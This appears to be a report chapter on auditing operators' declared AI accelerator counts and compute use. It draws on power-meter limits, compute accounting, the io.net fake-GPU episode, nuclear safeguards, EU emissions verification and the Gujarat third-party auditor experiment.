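A power meter costs little to read and doesn't interrupt anybody's work. Suppose a site draws 50 megawatts. If every chip is busy and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site has about 36,000 chips. If the chips are mostly idle and need 0.5 kilowatts each, it has 100,000. Both values are illustrative. A mixture is just as possible, since 20,000 busy chips and 44,000 idle ones would also draw 50 megawatts:

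20,000 × 1.4 + 44,000 × 0.5 = 50,000 kilowatts

The true number of accelerators could fall outside even the range from 36,000 to 100,000. It could be lower if ordinary servers use some of the electricity, or higher if some accelerators are switched off and use none. Electricity use therefore can't set an upper limit on the number of chips an operator possesses.

A site's power draw can limit how much computing its accelerators deliver. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 60,000 H100s at full load would need 84 megawatts, so a site that draws 50 megawatts can't be running them all at full load. Over a 730-hour month, 50 megawatts comes to 36.5 million kilowatt-hours, enough for 26 million chip-hours at full load. An operator that claims 40 million would need to explain the difference.

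Auditors should set these limits generously, because operators can reduce a chip's power without losing an equal share of its speed. Baker and colleagues explain that operations rise in proportion to clock speed, while power rises faster. If a power limit cut each chip's draw from 1.4 to 1.0 kilowatts and its speed by only 15 per cent, 50 megawatts would run 50,000 chips, which would do as much computing as 42,500 chips at full speed. An auditor who assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip would set the maximum at 36,000 chips.

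Turning electricity into operations runs into the same difficulty on a finer scale:

operations = energy used × operations per unit of energy

The second term changes with the length of the numbers, their values, the amount of data moved to and from memory, and the temperature. In Golden and colleagues' tests, A100s running matrix multiplications differed by about 500 megahertz in clock speed and 140 watts in power. Meta's throughput while training Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. Baker and colleagues think a model of one known type of work might still give only small errors. If the job is unknown, a power reading may give only a list of possible operation counts, such as one for training a model and another for answering users.

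Power readings are more informative during a timed challenge, when the auditor knows what the chips should be doing. If 10,000 chips go from idle to full load, the site's power draw should rise by about 9 megawatts. If the answers arrive on time but the draw rises by only 2 megawatts, most of the computing probably happened somewhere else.

### What the chips' own counters show

Accelerators also keep records of their activity, which services such as Fleet Intelligence collect. The "utilisation" reading is the most likely to mislead. On common monitoring tools it shows the share of time in which a chip was doing anything, so a chip that spends the whole hour on a slow task scores 100 per cent. Golden and colleagues looked at 286,212 of Meta's H100s running at 100 per cent utilisation and found that their average clock speeds ranged from about 945 to 1,980 megahertz. On work limited by calculation,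 the slowest of these chips would have delivered about half as much computing as the fastest.

An operator that multiplied busy hours by peak speed would therefore overstate its output, perhaps in good faith. Adding clock speeds to the calculation would help, but a chip can run at full clock speed and still spend most of its time waiting for memory. The operator also controls the software that gathers the readings. An auditor can check the readings against an independent power meter, which should catch large fabrications, such as a hall reported as busy that draws almost no electricity.

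### Compute accounting

Counters show that chips were busy. Compute accounting checks whether the jobs an operator reports would have kept that many chips busy. Scher and Thiergart describe it as a register of what the chips did. An auditor verifies entries, partly by rerunning pieces of the declared work, and works out how many chip-hours remain unexplained. Baker and colleagues set out three ways to do this calculation.

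| Approach | Total use of the chips | Use that the declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Active chip-hours | Declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best plausible utilisation) |
| Estimate operations from power | Energy × operations per unit of energy | Declared operations × allowance for repeated operations |
| Match physical patterns | Active chip-hours | Chip-hours whose power use or data traffic fits a verified job |

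The site with 10,000 H100s has 6.84 million active chip-hours in 30 days, after downtime, and its operator declares 1.95 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 at peak performs 7.11 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. If the auditor thinks 45 per cent is the highest utilisation possible for this kind of work, the declared jobs account for about 6.1 million chip-hours. The remaining 11 per cent of active chip-hours looks suspicious, even though the operator is honest and the gap arises because its chips run at 40 per cent utilisation.

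An auditor who assumes 40 per cent utilisation could miss undeclared work if the operator actually reaches 50. The declared work would appear to account for all the site's chip-hours but would use only 5.5 million, leaving a fifth of the site's capacity free for other work. Assuming a higher figure reduces this risk but makes the auditor more likely to accuse operators who are merely inefficient.

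A lender can look for missing chips with the same figures that Baker and colleagues use to look for undeclared work on known chips. At 45 per cent utilisation, 1.95 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days need at least 8,400 H100s, even with no downtime. If the operator had only 7,000, it couldn't have done all the work it reported. This argument fails if some of the work ran on another company's chips, so the records have to tie each job to particular chips.

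An auditor who estimates operations from power has to decide how to treat repeated calculations. Training programs often throw away intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. If a program performs four operations for every three that it strictly needs, an auditor who makes no allowance for the repeats will leave a quarter of an honest operator's computing unexplained. A generous allowance, however, would let a dishonest operator hide undeclared work in that quarter.

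Pattern matching requires neither estimate. A training job has a recognisable pattern of calculation and data exchange, and the auditor counts the chip-hours that show it. But an operator might be able to run the job in fewer chip-hours while keeping the pattern, a possibility that Baker and colleagues consider worth testing.

All three approaches depend on the declared jobs being real. If 5 per cent of an operator's records were invented, rerunning 60 random segments would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Rerunning 60 ten-minute segments on 64 chips would take 640 chip-hours, about 0.01 per cent of the site's total. Finding somewhere to run them is harder, because the operator won't hand its customers' data to the auditor and the auditor won't trust the operator's machines. Scher and Thiergart call for a data centre that both sides trust, and admit that this is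 a lot to ask.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to keep the data at the operator's site. Simple devices on the network cables would take cryptographic fingerprints of the traffic between servers and send only those to the auditor. The auditor would later pick fingerprints at random, and the operator would have to load the matching data into an isolated computer that reports only what both sides had agreed to disclose. The operator couldn't change the records after the fingerprints had left, so it couldn't fabricate a month of heavy use once the month was over. The system is meant to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent, but these figures are targets rather than results, and the paper is a working draft open to criticism.

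Some of the underlying calculations have been tested. Compute accounting requires an estimate of how long a declared job should take, and Golden and colleagues built a model that estimates this for training jobs. They tested it on 14 jobs, the largest of which used more than 64,000 GPUs. The model predicted the time within which 95 per cent of a job's training steps finish, with an average error of 2.3 per cent and a maximum of 5.4 per cent. When they replaced timings from the job itself with separate benchmarks of each operation, or with fitted curves, the largest error was 6.4 per cent.

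If the total time of a job were also off by 5.4 per cent, the auditor of the 10,000-chip site could be wrong by about 370,000 chip-hours a month, the equivalent of some 500 chips running constantly. That would be accurate enough to catch an operator that had declared 2,000 chips that did not exist. However, the model used detailed records that Meta made of its own jobs to run them better, and an operator with something to hide could supply false records.

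### GPUs that earned rewards before anyone tested them

The marketplace io.net rents out GPUs that their owners connect to it, and in 2024 it trusted the capacity they declared. That spring, the company was about to issue a digital token, and suppliers expected to receive some in return for the GPUs they had connected. People began declaring GPUs that didn't exist in the hope of a larger share, according to Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop*.

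In late April io.net's chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, wrote that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect in a surge ten days earlier. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* reports that he was answering critics, including the former drug-company executive Martin Shkreli, who had pointed to inconsistent GPU numbers on the site. The 1.8 million figure therefore comes from the company itself, which had a strong incentive to blame attackers at the time.

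After a security update, the number of active GPU connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000, according to ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024). Genuine GPUs also dropped out if their owners hadn't restarted and updated the software, so the 590,000 lost connections can't all be assumed fake, and the remaining 10,000 is not a verified count of the genuine GPUs.

The small amount of work on the network should have raised doubts earlier. io.net's chief strategy officer told critics that the company served "tens of thousands of compute hours per month". If that meant 50,000 GPU-hours, about 68 GPUs running continuously could have supplied them, whereas 600,000 GPUs could have supplied 438 million. A new marketplace may have few customers, so the low figure didn't prove that the GPUs were missing. But if io.net had given rewards for hours of completed work, as energy certificates are issued for metered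 electricity, declaring a nonexistent GPU would have earned nothing.

Before io.net made testing routine, it sent heavy jobs to suppliers it suspected and banned those that couldn't finish them, according to IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News*. Under the scheme described in io.net's *Proof of Work*, every device must solve a cryptographic puzzle each hour that takes considerable computing to solve and very little to check. The company also began showing separate figures for connected and verified GPUs on its website, CryptoRank reported.

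This is a small timed puzzle for each GPU, and it is expensive to run. A later version of *Proof of Work* tells suppliers to expect some load for up to 15 minutes an hour. If the puzzle occupied the whole chip for that long, a site with 10,000 H100s would lose 2,500 chip-hours every hour, worth about $5,900. A marketplace that can't visit its suppliers may have to accept this cost, but a lender with a contract and access to the building can test far less often. Passing the puzzle is also weak evidence of speed on AI work. io.net compares its method to the one the cryptocurrency Ethereum used to rely on, and a gaming card that does well at such puzzles may be far slower than an H100 at running a language model.

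## How nuclear safeguards and emissions trading audit declarations

io.net could ban a supplier whose GPUs failed a test. A registry of large data centres has harder decisions to make: how big a discrepancy to investigate, how much warning to give, who should do the checking, and what a false declaration should cost. Nuclear inspectors and Europe's carbon market have dealt with these questions for decades, and a trial in India has measured what happens when the audited company no longer chooses and pays its auditor.

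### Material unaccounted for

Most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons and must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors check these declarations one material balance area at a time. The agency's glossary of safeguards terms defines this as an area for which the amount of material entering, leaving and remaining can be determined (IAEA, 2022). A reactor's fuel store could be one such area, as could a workshop that presses uranium powder into pellets.

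The operator periodically takes a physical inventory, which means listing everything in the area. Inspectors come at the same time or soon afterwards to check the list against the material itself. The balance is then:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + increases − decreases − closing stock

This is the registry's stock equation, rearranged to show the gap. Inspectors can also locate a gap by applying the equation to small areas. If an operator with ten halls is 200 chips short and nine halls balance, inspectors only have to search the tenth. A hall with a controlled door would be a natural balance area for accelerators, because staff could record every server that passes through it.

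A gap in the material balance is normal at bulk facilities, which handle powders and liquids. Operators have to weigh and analyse the material, and every measurement has some error. If a fuel plant starts the year with 100 tonnes of uranium, receives 400, ships 390 and ends with 109, one tonne is unaccounted for. The IAEA expects the balance at this kind of plant to have a standard deviation of 0.3 per cent, or 1.2 tonnes on the 400 received. Measurement error alone would produce a gap of more than twice that, 2.4 tonnes, in only about one year in 20, so one missing tonne is no evidence of theft.

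Measurement error is dangerous when even a small loss matters, as it does at plants that recover plutonium from used fuel. The expected error at these plants is 1 per cent. For a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, the standard deviation is therefore 80 kilograms, and a test set at three standard deviations could miss a loss of up to 240 kilograms. The IAEA estimates that 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb. Because a theft smaller than the measurement error could be hidden in the declared gap, inspectors cannot rely on a yearly balance alone. They also use cameras and seals, and some operators update their accounts almost continuously.

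### Why a missing chip needs an explanation

Fuel assemblies at a reactor can be counted and identified individually. The IAEA says that the material unaccounted for at such "item facilities" should be zero, and that any other figure indicates a problem that should be investigated. The problem may be only a bookkeeping mistake.

Accelerators belong in this category. Counting them does not involve the kind of measurement error that the plutonium plant's margin allows for. In the earlier reconciliation of a Malaysian operator's records, 220 of 10,000 chips remained unexplained. The auditor should keep asking until the operator can say where each of the 220 is or admits that it cannot. An auditor who applied the plutonium plant's margin would instead close the case, because that margin would permit a gap of up to 300 chips.

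An operator could make the gap disappear by reporting 220 chips as scrapped. The IAEA calls entries that can be misused this way "MUF tuners", where MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". They include unverified discards and losses, which is one more reason for a registry to demand proof of destruction.

The IAEA also distinguishes between items missing nearly all, a substantial part, or only a little of their declared material, because each takes a different measurement to detect. For servers, the equivalent checks are switching them on, reading the chip identities and running a benchmark.

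Auditors can count chips, as nuclear inspectors count fuel assemblies, but they usually have to estimate delivered output, as inspectors estimate the nuclear material in powder. A registry should therefore allow a margin of error for declared output but none for the number of chips.

### Notice and random visits

The IAEA gives at least a week's notice of most routine inspections. It gives at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and it may make some routine inspections without notice. Inspectors often aim for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 per cent. By the sampling formula used earlier, they would need 23, 70 or 228 checks respectively to detect a shortfall of 100 chips in a fleet of 10,000 with those probabilities.

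The 20 per cent chance of finding a shortfall in one visit rises to 59 per cent over four quarterly visits, if the shortfall persists and inspectors draw a new sample each time. This requires only 92 checks in total. The burden on operators would be modest by nuclear standards. The IAEA may spend up to 50 person-days a year inspecting a single reactor, whereas the 295-chip sample described earlier takes two inspectors about a week.

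Nuclear fuel factories use an arrangement that would suit data centres well. Each day the operator sends details of its receipts, stocks and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox. Inspectors arrive at short notice on a randomly chosen date and compare the plant with what the operator has already declared. The operator cannot tailor its declarations to the visit because it makes them without knowing when inspectors will come.

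In a data centre, the daily message could list the chips that had arrived, left or changed servers. An inspector who found an unlisted chip in a server could then reject the excuse that a technician had installed it the week before. The method also makes it harder for sites to pass inspections with borrowed material. The IAEA sometimes inspects several plants at once to prevent such borrowing, and at fuel factories these short-notice random visits can replace the simultaneous ones. Two neoclouds that lent each other chips would have to declare every loan or risk a visit while the chips were in the wrong building.

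### What changed after Iraq

In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA had regularly inspected its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Some of the secret work took place in other buildings on the same site, but routine inspections gave access only to agreed points in declared facilities, and the declared fuel was accounted for.

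The agency already had the right to request a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed a reason, and its routine work was unlikely to provide one. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. A state that adopts it must describe every building on its nuclear sites, its research on nuclear fuel, and its manufacture and export of certain nuclear equipment. Inspectors can then look for inconsistencies, such as a factory that makes parts for a kind of plant the state says it doesn't have.

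The protocol also allows "complementary access". Inspectors may visit any place on a nuclear site to check for undeclared material, and certain other places to resolve a question or an inconsistency. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but two hours is enough for another building on a site they are already inspecting. They can look around, read records, measure radiation and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. The state may ask for "managed access", which lets it protect commercial secrets as long as the inspectors can still do their work.

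A similar rule for accelerators would require operators to list every building they own or rent, including warehouses and halls they describe as empty. Inspectors at a declared hall could ask to see the warehouse next door within two hours. To hide 500 chips, the operator would have to remove about 63 servers in that time, which would be hard to do unnoticed, though 24 hours' notice might be enough. Managed access would let the operator cover screens and customers' names before the visit.

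Complementary access applies only in states that choose to adopt the protocol, and it does not entitle inspectors to search a whole country at will. Inspectors need some indication of where to go, so a registry with the same powers would still depend on satellite images, purchase records and informants to find an undeclared warehouse.

### One year in the European carbon market

The EU Emissions Trading System obliges power stations, factories and airlines to hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent in other gases, that they emit. As with chips, the company itself reports the quantity. A cement plant that emits 400,000 tonnes in 2025 goes through these steps:

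1. Before the year begins, the plant has a monitoring plan that sets out how it will measure its fuel and raw materials and convert them into emissions. The national authority approves the plan.
2. During 2025 the plant takes the measurements and keeps the records.
3. In early 2026 it calculates its emissions and writes a report.
4. A verifier, which the plant has hired and a national body has accredited, compares the report with the records and the plan, normally visits the site, and issues an opinion.
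5. The plant submits the verified report by 31 March.
6. By 30 September it surrenders 400,000 allowances, which nobody can use again.

If the plant surrenders too few allowances, it pays a fine of €100 for each tonne not covered, adjusted for inflation since 2013, and must still surrender the missing allowances. If it submits no verified report, the authority makes a conservative estimate of its emissions, so the plant gains nothing by not reporting. An accelerator registry could likewise estimate the capacity of an operator that files nothing, using the highest figure consistent with sales records when checking an export limit and zero when assessing a loan.

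Verifiers of emissions reports apply a materiality level, the size at which errors make a report unacceptable. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) sets this level at 5 per cent of reported emissions for installations and airlines that emit up to 500,000 tonnes a year, and at 2 per cent for those that emit more.

The level is 20,000 tonnes for the cement plant, worth €1.4 million at an assumed price of €70 per tonne, and 40,000 tonnes for a steelworks that emits 2 million tonnes. The larger site is therefore allowed a larger error in tonnes, even though its percentage is stricter.

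Under the definition in EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's online collection of laws, an error below the materiality level can still be material if it could change how the authority treats the report. Verifiers have to consider errors together as well as one by one. Measurement uncertainty that the monitoring rules permit does not count as an error, so verifiers separate an imprecise meter from a wrong statement, much as the IAEA separates measurement error from missing material.

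The exception for small errors would be essential for accelerators. An operator that rents 750 H100s to Chinese companies provides 11.85 million TPP, just below the US limit of 12 million. If it has undercounted by 15 chips, or 2 per cent, the true figure is 12.09 million and its supplier needs a licence. An error of the same size would hardly affect a bank lending against the chips, which would lose $375,000 of collateral out of nearly $19 million. The registry should record exact numbers and let each user decide what size of error matters.

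### Reasonable and limited assurance

A verifier can offer two levels of assurance. European emissions reports require reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. The verifier states that the report is free of material errors and must test enough of the underlying data to support that statement. Limited assurance takes less work, mainly interviews and comparisons of figures, and the verifier concludes only that nothing they noticed suggests a material error.

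Limited and reasonable assurance can look alike to a lender. An auditor could give limited assurance on a declared 10,000 chips after reading invoices, talking to the site manager and comparing the total with the electricity bill. Those checks would probably expose an operator with only 5,000 chips, but not one with 9,700. Reasonable assurance would also require the auditor to open servers.

European Commission rules require a verified report to be reliable for its users. But neither level of assurance corresponds to a fixed percentage, so a reader cannot tell how large a shortfall the verifier would have found. Contracts for accelerator audits should state the size of shortfall the audit must be able to detect and the probability of detecting it, for example a 95 per cent chance of detecting a 1 per cent shortfall.

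### When the audited company pays

European plants choose and pay their own verifiers. In the Genscape case, a paid auditor overlooked fraud in fuel credits, but one case doesn't show how common such leniency is. The best evidence comes from the industrial Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential have had to submit yearly audits since 1996.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment on 473 of these factories, most of them textile plants. At 240 of them, the factory went on choosing and paying its auditor. The other 233 came under new rules:

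- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, about $900, enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning the factory.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

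Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for dust from their boilers, while the engineers' measurements put it at 59 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, but few of the true readings were. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29 per cent of readings. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors had probably never taken the measurements.

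The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly one reading in 20. Factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest ones. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones, which suggests that the rules changed auditors' behaviour and did not merely attract better auditors.

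The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. It also took place under one regulator in one state. European verifiers answer to accreditation bodies and might behave better than Gujarat's auditors did. But misreporting was widespread in Gujarat even though the rules required auditors to get a new certificate every two years, limited them to three consecutive years at the same factory, and made a false report grounds for losing the certificate. Duflo and colleagues also cite evidence from finance, a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared a credit-rating agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the first agency appeared to have more business at stake.

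### Choosing auditors for a registry

The Gujarat results support having a registry that assigns auditors and pays them from a fee on every registered chip. If an audit of 10,000 H100s costs $50,000 and repeat checks add a fifth, the fee is $6 a chip, less than the price of renting the chip for three hours. When Nvidia counts its own customers' chips, it is in much the same position as a Gujarat auditor under the old rules.

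Operators might object that a randomly chosen auditor could also work for a competitor. The IAEA lets a state reject a proposed inspector but not choose one, and a registry could adopt the same rule with a limit on refusals. Central appointment does not guarantee honest audits, because a government eager to attract data centres might prefer lenient auditors. A foreign regulator or a lender should therefore be able to order its own repeat checks.

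Repeat checks would work better for chips than for pollution. Pollution changes from day to day, so two honest auditors may get different readings, but a chip should still be in the same server a few days later unless the operator has reported moving it. Suppose an auditor finds three chips missing from a sample of 295 and records them as present. A second auditor who repeats a random fifth of the checks has a 49 per cent chance of checking at least one of the three. If the first auditor did this for five clients, and each client's sample was rechecked in the same way, it would have a 97 per cent chance of being caught at least once.

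A registry also has to choose between routine visits and challenge visits, which are prompted by suspicion. Al Ramiah and colleagues take the chemical weapons treaty as one of their models. Any member may demand a challenge inspection of another, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years, probably because a demand amounts to a public accusation. The IAEA has seldom used its special inspections either, and North Korea refused one in 1993. Random short-notice visits don't imply an accusation, so a registry should use them for most of its checks and keep challenge visits for when it has specific evidence, such as a serial number that turns up in another country.

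### How large the penalty has to be

For an operator that cares only about money, honesty pays if:

chance of detection × total cost if caught > gain from the false declaration

The total cost includes fines, repaid profits and lost business. For example, an operator with 1,000 H100s, all open to a Chinese tenant, might declare 750 to stay below the export threshold. If each chip rents for $2.35 an hour and costs an assumed 35 cents an hour to run, the undeclared 250 earn 250 × 8,760 × $2.00 = $4.38 million a year in profit. This assumes that the tenant uses them constantly and no other customer wants them.

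| Chance of detection in a year | Cost needed to remove the gain |
|---|---|
| 95% | $4.6 million |
| 50% | $8.8 million |
| 20% | $21.9 million |
| 5% | $87.6 million |

The threat of an $87.6 million fine does little to deter a company that can't pay it. If an operator's only assets are its 1,000 chips, worth $25 million, no fine can cost it more than that. To deter cheating, the chance of detection must then be at least 4.38 ÷ 25, or 17.5 per cent. If the chips lose half their value, the chance must be at least 35 per cent, and a company that bought them with borrowed money has even less to lose. Large fines therefore cannot make up for weak inspections of small operators. Losing access to new chips, or criminal charges against managers, may deter them more.

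The European carbon price gives a similar result. If the cement plant understates its emissions by 20,000 tonnes, it saves €1.4 million. If caught, it owes that amount plus a fine of €2 million at the original rate, or €3.4 million in all. These payments alone would deter it only if the chance of detection exceeded 41 per cent, although countries can also punish false reporting itself.

Heavy penalties also frighten honest operators, who make mistakes when declaring thousands of chips. Before issuing an opinion, verifiers in the carbon market ask plants to correct errors. A registry could likewise accept corrections without penalty until it announces a visit, and reserve heavy fines for false entries still uncorrected by then.

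### Where chips differ from uranium and carbon

The nuclear comparison fails first because chips are more numerous and easier to move than fuel assemblies. A large reactor typically holds between 150 and 200 assemblies, each weighing more than half a tonne, and moving used assemblies requires a crane and heavy shielding. A data centre may hold 100,000 chips. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so two people with a trolley can remove $200,000 worth of accelerators. Nuclear material is also traded rarely enough for states to announce most exports at least two weeks ahead, whereas operators and dealers trade chips constantly. The continuous monitoring that Scher and Thiergart propose is much harder with thousands of legitimate movements a month.

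Uranium and plutonium give off radiation, so inspectors can recognise them through a container and find traces in a room after the material is gone. Chips emit nothing distinctive when switched off, and an inspector cannot tell from an empty hall how many it held last month. However, newer chips can prove their identity by signing a fresh challenge, which fuel assemblies cannot do. An auditor can also count chips on site, whereas an emissions verifier has to reconstruct carbon dioxide emissions from records because the gas has already left the chimney.

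Time matters more for chips than for nuclear material or carbon emissions. Plutonium stays usable in weapons for thousands of years, so finding an old loss still matters a great deal. A missing accelerator may be obsolete before an investigation ends. In the carbon market, 21 months pass between the start of a reporting year and the deadline for surrendering allowances. In that time an operator could buy a chip, pledge it to a bank, sell it abroad and replace it with a newer model. A registry should therefore expect daily declarations and make frequent small checks, because the chips may have changed owners by the time a thorough yearly audit finds the gap.
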